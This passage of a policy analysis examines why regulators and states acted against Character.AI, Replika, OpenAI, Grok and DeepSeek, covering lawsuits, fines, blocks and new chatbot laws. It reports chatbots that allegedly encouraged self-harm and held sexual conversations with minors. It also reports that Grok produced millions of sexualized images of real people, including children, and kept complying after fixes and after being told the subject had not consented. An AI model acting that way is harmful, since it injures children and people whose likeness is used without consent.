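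Company size better explains whom the states sued. Eight of the ten examples of harm to children in the December letter come from a single report on Character.AI, a much smaller service. Yet Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia all signed that letter and later sued OpenAI. Harm at a small company helped start the campaign, but the largest company became its main target. Kentucky and Pennsylvania did sue Character.AI.

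ChatGPT may also have done more damage than its rivals. If all chatbots were equally dangerous, one with half the market would account for about half of the incidents. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's actual share is higher, because nobody publishes comparable incident rates for different chatbots. Reporters and lawyers also look hardest at the best-known chatbot, and a complaint against OpenAI lists only ChatGPT's failures.

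A rich defendant also attracts private law firms. Three lawyers from one such firm, Keller Postman, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Private firms that represent states often work for a share of the proceeds, so they have little reason to pursue a start-up with no money. But a state gains nothing from a penalty that the defendant cannot pay. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a legal blog's unofficial tally, counts about 80 tort and state suits against OpenAI in the United States and argues that lawyers should already consider how a bankruptcy would play out. The states therefore have a motive to settle for payments over many years, as they did with Meta.

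Party politics has influenced which attorneys general sue over what ChatGPT tells its users more than which ones object to it, and Republicans have been quicker to go to court. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as are those of Florida and Texas. In August, 15 attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the testing incident, and State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* describes all of them as Republicans. But the campaign is not purely partisan, since Democrats lead the 42-state investigation and brought the Arizona and California suits.

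Elections may have affected when the states sued. Six of the eight states elected an attorney general on November 3, 2026, twenty days after the suits. If officials feared the users of a popular service, as the idea of platform power implies, this would have been a bad time to sue over the country's leading chatbot. They evidently expected voters to approve, or at least not to mind. They also chose their demands carefully. The reported demands would make ChatGPT safer, more honestly advertised and perhaps slower to improve, but would not take it away from its users.

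## Companion chatbots: few users and early, severe pressure

Italy blocked a companion chatbot, Replika, eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT. Kentucky sued the maker of another, Character.AI, five months before Florida sued OpenAI. Replika, from the company Luka, gives each user a virtual friend or partner. Character.AI, from Character Technologies, lets people talk to characters that they or other users have invented. Both had far fewer users than ChatGPT when authorities acted:

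| Date | Companion chatbot | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Replika: about 2 million users | About 100 million a month | 50 times |
| October 2024 | Character.AI: about 20 million a month | About 250 million a week | At least 12 times |
| January 2026 | Character.AI: over 20 million a month | More than 800 million a week | About 40 times |

The comparison is rough because a weekly count understates ChatGPT's monthly audience, and a count of everyone who had ever registered with Replika would be several times higher. Still, Character.AI's audience hardly grew between October 2024, when a bereaved mother sued the company, and January 2026, when Kentucky sued it. Audience growth therefore cannot explain why the pressure increased over that period.

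### Italy's order against Replika

On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited press reports and tests in which Replika gave children sexually inappropriate answers. The app asked for no proof of age and did not block users who said they were minors. The Garante also worried about emotionally fragile adults, because Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve users' mood.

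That month Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and in March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The timing suggests that the order contributed to the removal, but Luka may have had other reasons. Some users were so distressed by the change in their companions that moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. A sudden restriction can evidently hurt people who are attached to a chatbot, even when it is justified.

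In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis, informing users poorly and failing to check their ages. It found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still inadequate.

### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

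In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that Garcia could sue over the app as a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if no single sentence in a conversation was unlawful, so the ruling gave other plaintiffs a way to avoid much of the free speech argument. The judge did not decide whether the design had caused the death.

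Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, so no jury decided the case. The May 2025 decision remains an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow.

The lawsuit also led to regulatory pressure. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states began investigating the company after the suit.

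### The federal inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Character Technologies was the only small company on the list, which did not include Luka.

The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, and handle personal information from conversations. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change their chatbots. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published findings or brought a case based on the inquiry.

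### California's SB 243

California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants in smart speakers.

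ChatGPT probably meets this definition, because it can remember users and many people talk to it about their lives. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also thinks the law may cover chatbots not designed for purely social use.

Size doesn't matter under SB 243. It has no threshold for users, revenue or staff, so a student who offers a companion chatbot to ten Californians has the same duties as OpenAI:

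- The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
- It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
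- It must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- From July 2027 it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The duties toward minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that checks ages carefully takes on more duties than one that doesn't ask. The suicide protocol avoids this problem because it covers all users.

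Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They replaced outside audits with self-reporting and added the exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. The exemptions help some large technology companies, as Stigler's theory would predict, but they don't help the leading general chatbots.

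Other states followed quickly. Eichen and Leong (2026) count 11 states with chatbot laws as of June 2026, among them New York, whose law took effect before California's. They find the laws broadly similar, but the details vary:

- Oregon requires the chatbot to interrupt a conversation and refer the user to crisis help when it detects suicidal thoughts. It also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).
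- Washington restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors. IAPP gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.
- Idaho and Nebraska regulate "conversational AI", a term that does not single out companions.

The Oregon and Washington laws take effect in January 2027, and the Idaho and Nebraska laws in July. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

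Washington's rule restricts a companion chatbot's behavior the most. An operator can add a hotline number or a reminder without retraining the model, but preventing a chatbot from acting as a teenager's girlfriend requires different training or a filter on its answers.

### What Character.AI changed, and when

Character.AI tightened its rules in stages, each soon after new pressure. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more cautious model for users under 18.

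The largest change came on October 29, 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 from November 24. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 243 sixteen days earlier, and senators had just proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors. No law yet required Character.AI to do this, since SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots.

The company had a commercial reason to do more than the law required. Judging by figures from the later bankruptcy, minors held about a tenth of its US accounts, but the most damaging lawsuits involved them. OpenAI, which had more money to spend on safeguards, kept its teenage users and built a version of ChatGPT for them.

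### Kentucky's lawsuit

On January 8, 2026, six weeks after the restriction took effect, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, still sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It was the first case any state had brought over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies has five counts. The first is for deception under the state's consumer-protection act, because the company called children's safety a top priority while its chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm and had sexual conversations with minors. Three counts concern the collection and use of children's data, one of them under a privacy law that had taken effect a week earlier. The last is unjust enrichment, a claim that the company should hand over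 profits it made through unlawful conduct.

Kentucky's complaint is partly about the chatbots' humanlike design. The company had advertised its characters as "good at pretending to be real", and some of them posed as psychologists or doctors. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint describes a minor who mentioned suicidal intent about 50 times without anyone alerting the parents or trying to get the child professional help. Kentucky also argues that minors can easily evade the new restriction with a false birthdate and that a remaining feature, Stories, still exposes them to romantic and violent plots.

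The state says the founders knew the risks from their time at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that executives declined to release. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that a start-up could move faster. If Shazeer is right, small companies may attract early pressure partly because they release products that large ones consider too risky.

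Kentucky's complaint draws partly on confidential documents that Character Technologies gave to investigators, an advantage Florida lacked against OpenAI. Kentucky released the complaint without redactions in October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

The state wants a permanent injunction and $2,000 for each willful violation. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the US population, so it should have roughly 28,000 of the 2.1 million US accounts that belong to minors. If the court counted one violation per account, the penalty would be:

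28,000 × $2,000 = $56 million

That is more than buyers have since offered for the company's assets, so a single medium-sized state could in principle bankrupt a company of this size.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The operational problem alone was enough to explain the filing. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

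Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. Regulatory pressure therefore contributed to the failure but probably did not cause it. It may have done more damage by discouraging investors, who have kept other unprofitable AI developers in business.

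The bankruptcy gave the states new leverage. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of chats from more than 21 million US accounts. The states complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

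On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a license and other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) specifies that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. This meets one of the states' main objections, though the company does not credit the states with the change. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

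### Why companion chatbots came first

| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at first action | About 2 million users | About 20 million monthly users |
| Time since launch | 5 years | 2 years to the first investigations, 40 months to Kentucky's suit |
| Trigger | Press reports and tests of answers to children | A teenager's death and his mother's lawsuit |
| Instrument | Emergency order, then a fine | Investigations, state lawsuits and objections in bankruptcy court |
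| Behavior demanded | No sexual content for minors, and age checks | No sexual or self-harm content for minors, and honest safety claims |
| Result | Limits on erotic role-play, and a €5 million fine | No open-ended chat for minors |

The pressure came while companion chatbots had few users, but not always soon after launch. Replika had been available for five years before Italy acted. Kentucky sued Character Technologies 40 months after Character.AI's launch, and Florida sued OpenAI 42 months after ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT had about 45 times as many users. Product age predicts the timing of these two lawsuits better than user count does, but two cases could easily match by chance.

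Vulnerable users were central to both companion cases. But ChatGPT almost certainly has more users who are minors than Character.AI does, so the number of minors cannot explain why Character.AI faced pressure first. Their share of users doesn't explain it well either, since minors hold 10% of Character.AI's US accounts but make up more than a fifth of the US population. The recorded share is probably too low, because children can lie about their age.

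The emotional design of the products better explains the pressure. OpenAI can say that a user became attached to a tool meant for other purposes, but companion chatbot companies sell attachment. When a teenager falls in love with one of their chatbots, the product has worked as intended, so it is easier to argue that the company is responsible.

A death that reporters and officials could point to clearly mattered in Character.AI's case, since the state investigations followed the Garcia suit. But regulators can act without one, as the Garante did against Replika.

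A small company's inability to resist legal pressure explains the consequences it faces better than it explains why it was targeted. At its peak monthly rate, Character Technologies earned at most about $64 million a year, compared with OpenAI's annualized $50 billion. But attorneys general looking for easy opponents could have sued dozens of other companion apps that are just as weak, and most have faced no state lawsuit.

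### Pressure per user

The two Italian fines offer the cleanest comparison of pressure per user, because the same authority imposed both under the same law:

- Replika: €5 million ÷ 2 million users = €2.50 per user
- ChatGPT: €15 million ÷ 100 million users = €0.15 per user

Luka's fine was about 17 times as high per user as OpenAI's, which a court has since annulled. Character Technologies has also faced more state lawsuits relative to its number of users. At least two states have sued it, or one for every 10 million monthly users, while 11 have sued OpenAI, or one for every 109 million weekly users.

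These ratios are high partly because the companies are small. Even one lawsuit gives a company with few users a high ratio, and a fair average would have to include the many companion apps that nobody has sued, whose ratio is zero. The numbers do show that a small user base does not reliably protect a company, which counts against a simple version of the claim that pressure grows with use.

### From companions to general chatbots

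Concern about companions spread to general chatbots within about a year. The FTC's orders and the attorneys general's December 2025 letter went to both kinds of company. Florida and the states that followed it then used much of Kentucky's theory against OpenAI. China has taken a narrower approach, with separate rules for humanlike services.

General chatbots had also become more like companions. ChatGPT gained a memory and a warmer manner, and in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI with allegations much like Garcia's. The earlier cases gave the states a tested legal theory to use against OpenAI, though they might have sued the company even if Character.AI had never existed. SB 243's definition was broad enough to cover ChatGPT, so California did not need a second law.

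## Grok: a small market share and a fast reaction

Grok comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared in underwear or in sexual positions. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly as a reply, and officials reacted within days.

Grok had been available for about 26 months and had already had some trouble with authorities. In July 2025, for example, a Turkish court blocked some of its posts for insulting President Erdoğan. It was still a small chatbot. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, which comes from a marketing firm and not from xAI. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time,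 and Gemini about 650 million monthly users. Grok's part of the combined count for these three chatbots is:

83.5 ÷ (800 + 650 + 83.5) = 5.4%

This is only a rough stand-in for market share, because many people use more than one chatbot and the ChatGPT count is weekly.

### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate of the number of sexualized images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X once sued. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images would be sexualized.

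CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, which The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* described as one every 41 seconds. Out of 4.6 million images, 23,000 corresponds to only about 100 in the sample, so chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle's phrase "at least 23,000" makes the estimate sound more certain than it is.

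Sampling error has little effect on the 3 million estimate, but the definition of "sexualized" matters because CCDH included people in swimwear. CCDH also did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from pictures of invented ones, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The number of people whose photos Grok altered without their consent is unknown. The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. That is at least 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 270,000 for men, women and children, so the two counts agree on the order of magnitude.

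Grok produced many such images despite its small audience because so many of its users made them. Three million images is about one for every 28 monthly users. ChatGPT would have produced as many if one in every 270 of its weekly users had made one image.

Outsiders could count these images only because Grok posted them in public, where victims, reporters and ministers could also see them without a leak or a lawsuit. By contrast, the evidence against ChatGPT and Character.AI was mostly in private conversations.

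### Four weeks of official action

Ofcom, Britain's media and online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, a week after the start of CCDH's count, and gave it until January 9 to explain itself (RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*). Other authorities followed:

| Date in 2026 | Authority and instrument | Demand | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
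| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; the Philippines follows | Safeguards against sexualized images | Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, Indonesia on February 1 with conditions |
| January 12 | Ofcom investigates X | Assessment and reduction of the risk of illegal content | Open, with no provisional decision |
| January 14 | California's attorney general investigates xAI | An end to making and distributing such images | Apparently unresolved |
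| January 23 | 35 attorneys general write to xAI | No more such images, removal of existing ones, and control for X users over edits to their photos | Not binding; no separate result known |
| January 26 | The European Commission investigates X | Assessment and reduction of the risks that Grok creates | Open |

The blocks were the harshest measures and also the shortest-lived. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) links the end of some blocks to new safety measures. The three governments blocked Grok but left X open. This fits the idea of platform power, because few people relied on Grok, while blocking X would have cut off many more.

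California sent a cease-and-desist letter two days after it opened its investigation. French prosecutors who were already investigating X added the images to their investigation. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Musk had at first reposted Grok's pictures of himself and others in bikinis.

The European and British regulators began quickly, but neither has reached a decision after almost eleven months. On October 14, Ofcom set aside the part of its case about protecting children from harmful content. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it did so after X immediately fixed a fault that had sometimes let accounts without a verified age reach pornography. The fault had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. Ofcom is still examining whether X met its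 duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a service.

### What xAI restricted

xAI introduced its limits in stages:

1. On January 9, the day of Ofcom's deadline, it restricted the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget objected that this merely turned the problem into a premium feature.
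2. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and this time the limit covered paying users too.
3. At the same time, X blocked Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such pictures are illegal.

The second limit applied worldwide and the third only in certain countries, so the images Grok would generate from scratch depended on the user's location. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open, according to Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*. The timing suggests that officials forced these changes but does not show which officials did, because the second and third limits came four days after Indonesia's block, two days after Ofcom opened its case and on the same day as California's announcement.

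The limits did not work well at first. Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked Grok to sexualize them. Grok did so for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, chance could explain the drop. Grok complied even when the reporters wrote that the person in the photo had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was still citing this finding in October. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request. Developers evidently knew how to prevent these images, and the companies with the most users were already doing it.

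In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. A service can host old images after its model has stopped making new ones, so the finding is weaker evidence about the model than the Reuters tests. Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom did not include the results in its October update.

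xAI may simply have had too few people for the work. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the team responsible for preventing major harms consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

### How X's size brought Grok under the law

The European Commission and Ofcom both directed their Grok investigations at X rather than at Grok as a chatbot, because xAI had built Grok into a social network that already had legal duties.

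In the EU these duties depend on size. A service enters the DSA's top tier at 45 million monthly users, and X has roughly twice that many. The Commission opened a new case to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had fined X over other breaches seven weeks earlier. X should have submitted a separate risk assessment before deploying the most critical functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission also extended its older investigation of X's recommendation system because X had switched to one based on Grok.

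Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X was legally required to assess Grok because it is either part of X or one of the "related systems" that the DSA requires a platform to assess. If the Commission reads that phrase broadly against X, it will have a precedent for applying the top tier's duties to ChatGPT conversations that don't use web search.

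Distribution mattered even more clearly under British law. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* records that Ofcom announced on February 3 that it could not investigate xAI or the creation of illegal images by Grok as a stand-alone product. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Ofcom would therefore have authority over a picture Grok made of a woman in a bikini on X, but perhaps not over the same picture made in a separate app.

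X's size mattered less in Britain than in the EU because Britain's illegal-content duties also apply to small services. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* counts more than 90 platforms that Ofcom investigated in under a year. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site over its age checks, and in the same month as the X case it opened an investigation into Novi, the little-known company behind Joi.com. This suggests that regulators don't pursue only famous companies.

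### Britain's changes to the law

Within two weeks, the British government responded to the gap that Ofcom had described. On February 16 it promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content (PC Gamer, *'No platform gets a free pass'*). On March 2, two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the amendment they had drafted would let ministers bring unregulated chatbots under the Act. Parliament passed the amendment at the end of April as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

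The Act lets a minister impose the new duties on chatbots by regulation, rather than imposing them directly. The regulations can cover any "AI service", defined as an internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of what it does. The definition has no user or revenue threshold, but the minister may exempt particular kinds of service and set threshold conditions like those that already sort social networks into categories. The Online Safety Act places its greatest obligations on high-risk, high-reach services, as Pinsent Masons notes, and chatbots could face a similar scheme. Whether the duties will depend on a service's size is still undecided. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it presents draft regulations first.

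Section 99 of the Act, the nudification ban, makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating intimate images of people, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. It has applied since June 29, 2026, to individuals and companies of every size, and directors who consent to the offense are also liable. A general image generator is covered if a reasonable person would consider that its maker supplies it for this use. Developers can defend themselves by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual images. A court might expect more steps from Google than from a student, although the section does not include that distinction.

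Calls for this ban came before the Grok episode. The Children's Commissioner for England made one in 2025, and Hanson and Levitt wrote in an earlier letter that the government had already announced the ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls. A third offense, creating or requesting such an image of an adult, applies to users. It comes from a 2025 law and, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*, took effect on February 6. The power over chatbots is the change that most clearly came from the Grok episode. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) links this change directly to Ofcom's admission that it lacked sufficient powers.

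Stephenson Harwood also notes that this power covers only illegal content, which leaves out much of the chatbot output that could harm a child. A second Act passed in April lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features. In July the government planned mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, according to MLex's *UK child-safety plans include mandatory AI chatbot breaks; no VPN ban*.

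The EU adopted its own ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in December 2026. The ban is part of the AI Act, whose prohibitions apply to companies of any size. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it, because the Commission had not yet finished enforcing its existing rules against X.

### Who pays for the incident

The size of Grok's audience explains little about the speed of the reaction. Officials acted because millions of images were in public view and anyone could see what was wrong with them, whereas sycophancy is harder to recognize. Grok also had a famous owner and a large platform, so the case does not show that an unknown chatbot would have met the same reaction. Nudification apps had existed for years, and Ofcom had fined one of them, but it was the Grok case that prompted Parliament to extend the law to chatbots in general.

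That extension will also apply to companies that did not cause it. ChatGPT already falls partly under the Online Safety Act because it searches the web, but the new regulations could also cover what it produces from its model alone. This should require little change from OpenAI and Google on sexualized images of real people, which their chatbots already refused to make. The duties may go much further, because illegal content also includes fraud and terrorist material, and a developer would have to assess and limit the risk of each. OpenAI has more than ten times Grok's audience, so it has far more conversations to check, but it also has far more revenue to pay for the checks.

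## DeepSeek abroad: scrutiny within days of a sudden rise

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, opened its web chatbot to users abroad in November 2023, and for almost fifteen months no foreign authority seems to have acted against it. In January 2025 its new phone app reached the top of the download charts, and a day later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, demanded information from the company. Of the nine cases, this one is the closest to a natural experiment, because DeepSeek's popularity changed while most other factors, including its owners, its servers in China and the laws that applied to it, stayed the same.

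| Date | Event | Days before or after the app led Apple's US chart |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2023 | DeepSeek opens its web chatbot, also to users in Italy | −452 |
| December 26, 2024 | It releases the model V3 | −32 |
| January 15, 2025 | It releases the phone app worldwide | −12 |
| January 20 | It releases R1, a model that reasons step by step | −7 |
| January 27 | The app leads Apple's US chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value | 0 |
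| January 28 | Italy demands information | 1 |
| January 30 | Italy orders a block | 3 |
| January 31 | Taiwan and Texas bar DeepSeek from government devices | 4 |
| February 4 | Australia does the same | 8 |
| February 7 | South Korea announces an investigation | 11 |
| February 15 | DeepSeek suspends new downloads in South Korea | 19 |
| June 27 | Berlin reports the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | 151 |
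| July 24, 2026 | The US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek | 543 |

The launch dates for the web chatbot and the app come from DeepSeek's statements to Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025). The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days. Another firm, Wiseapp Retail, estimated about 1.2 million users in South Korea in the fourth week of January.

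### Blocks over personal data

The Garante first gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Its press release, Garante's *AI* (2025), warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. DeepSeek replied within a day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian stores, and was not subject to EU privacy law.

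The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy at once. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the GDPR violations: DeepSeek had not cooperated, its privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, it gave no clear legal basis for each use of data, it stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and it had no representative in the EU. The list does not mention anything the chatbot said or refused to say.

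South Korea's privacy regulator had similar complaints, but there DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and accepted a recommendation to suspend new downloads. Investigators had detected the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to IAPP. On April 24, the regulator told DeepSeek to secure a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator also found that DeepSeek had lacked safeguards for the data of children under 14, and the company added age checks.

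According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), if DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within 10 days, they would have the force of a correction order, and the company would have to report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek could decide for itself when to return, and it did so on April 28, after 72 days, with a privacy policy in Korean. It had accepted only part of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. ChatGPT's return to Italy was similarly quick, and its developer had also negotiated with the regulator.

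Germany had more trouble taking action against DeepSeek, which had no office in the EU. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on May 6 to either withdraw its app in Germany, stop sending data to China, or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google. The commissioner objected to the app under the GDPR's rules for data transfers, but reported it under a Digital Services Act provision for illegal content. Apple and Google had to review the report promptly but could decide not to block the app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores the judges of complex privacy disputes.

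### Bans on government systems

Taiwan, Texas and Australia cited the security of official information when they banned DeepSeek from government devices. Such a ban is easier to impose than a block on public use, because a government can decide what its own staff may install without showing a privacy violation. It also doesn't restrict private users.

The US federal order went further, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products developed with its models. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

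Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the department gave two main reasons. Prompts typed by officials or contractors could reach China, where the authorities have broad access to company servers, and the models might contain malware or other weaknesses. The concern about data applies mainly to services that DeepSeek hosts. An American company can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending anything to China, so only the second reason clearly justifies banning that company's product.

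### One demand about the chatbot's answers

AGCM made the only demand that directly concerned model behavior. In April 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek did not properly warn users about hallucinations, or answers with false or invented information. The chat window's only warning was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. According to AGCM's *Bollettino n. 23 del 16 giugno 2025* (2025), the authority asked DeepSeek how many Italians had used its services, so it evidently didn't know the number when it opened the case.

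AGCM closed the case in December 2025 without finding a violation, after making DeepSeek's promises binding. DeepSeek had to add permanent warnings in Italian and translate its terms of use. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering training data more carefully, training its models further on specialized questions and answers, and prioritizing authoritative sources when the models look things up. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and could be fined up to €10 million for a breach. But AGCM considered the warnings sufficient on their own, and its decision sets no maximum rate of hallucination. A breach of the promise about training would be hard to prove.

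AGCM obtained similar warnings from France's Mistral and the Turkish chatbot service NOVA AI, though only DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). Chinese ownership therefore does not explain the demand for warnings.

The case also shows that the Garante's order had achieved little. The order forbade DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, which in effect meant it had to stop serving them. More than ten months later, on December 10, 2025, AGCM's staff chatted with DeepSeek, and AGCM was agreeing with the company on how to improve its service to Italians.

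A third Italian authority, the communications regulator AGCOM, argued that the Digital Services Act should govern the case. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), it classed DeepSeek as functionally a search engine, citing a passage in the AI Act's preamble that describes chatbots searching the web. AGCM replied that DeepSeek's search function was optional and that a service had to be an intermediary to count as a search engine. The European Commission has since taken a view of ChatGPT closer to AGCOM's.

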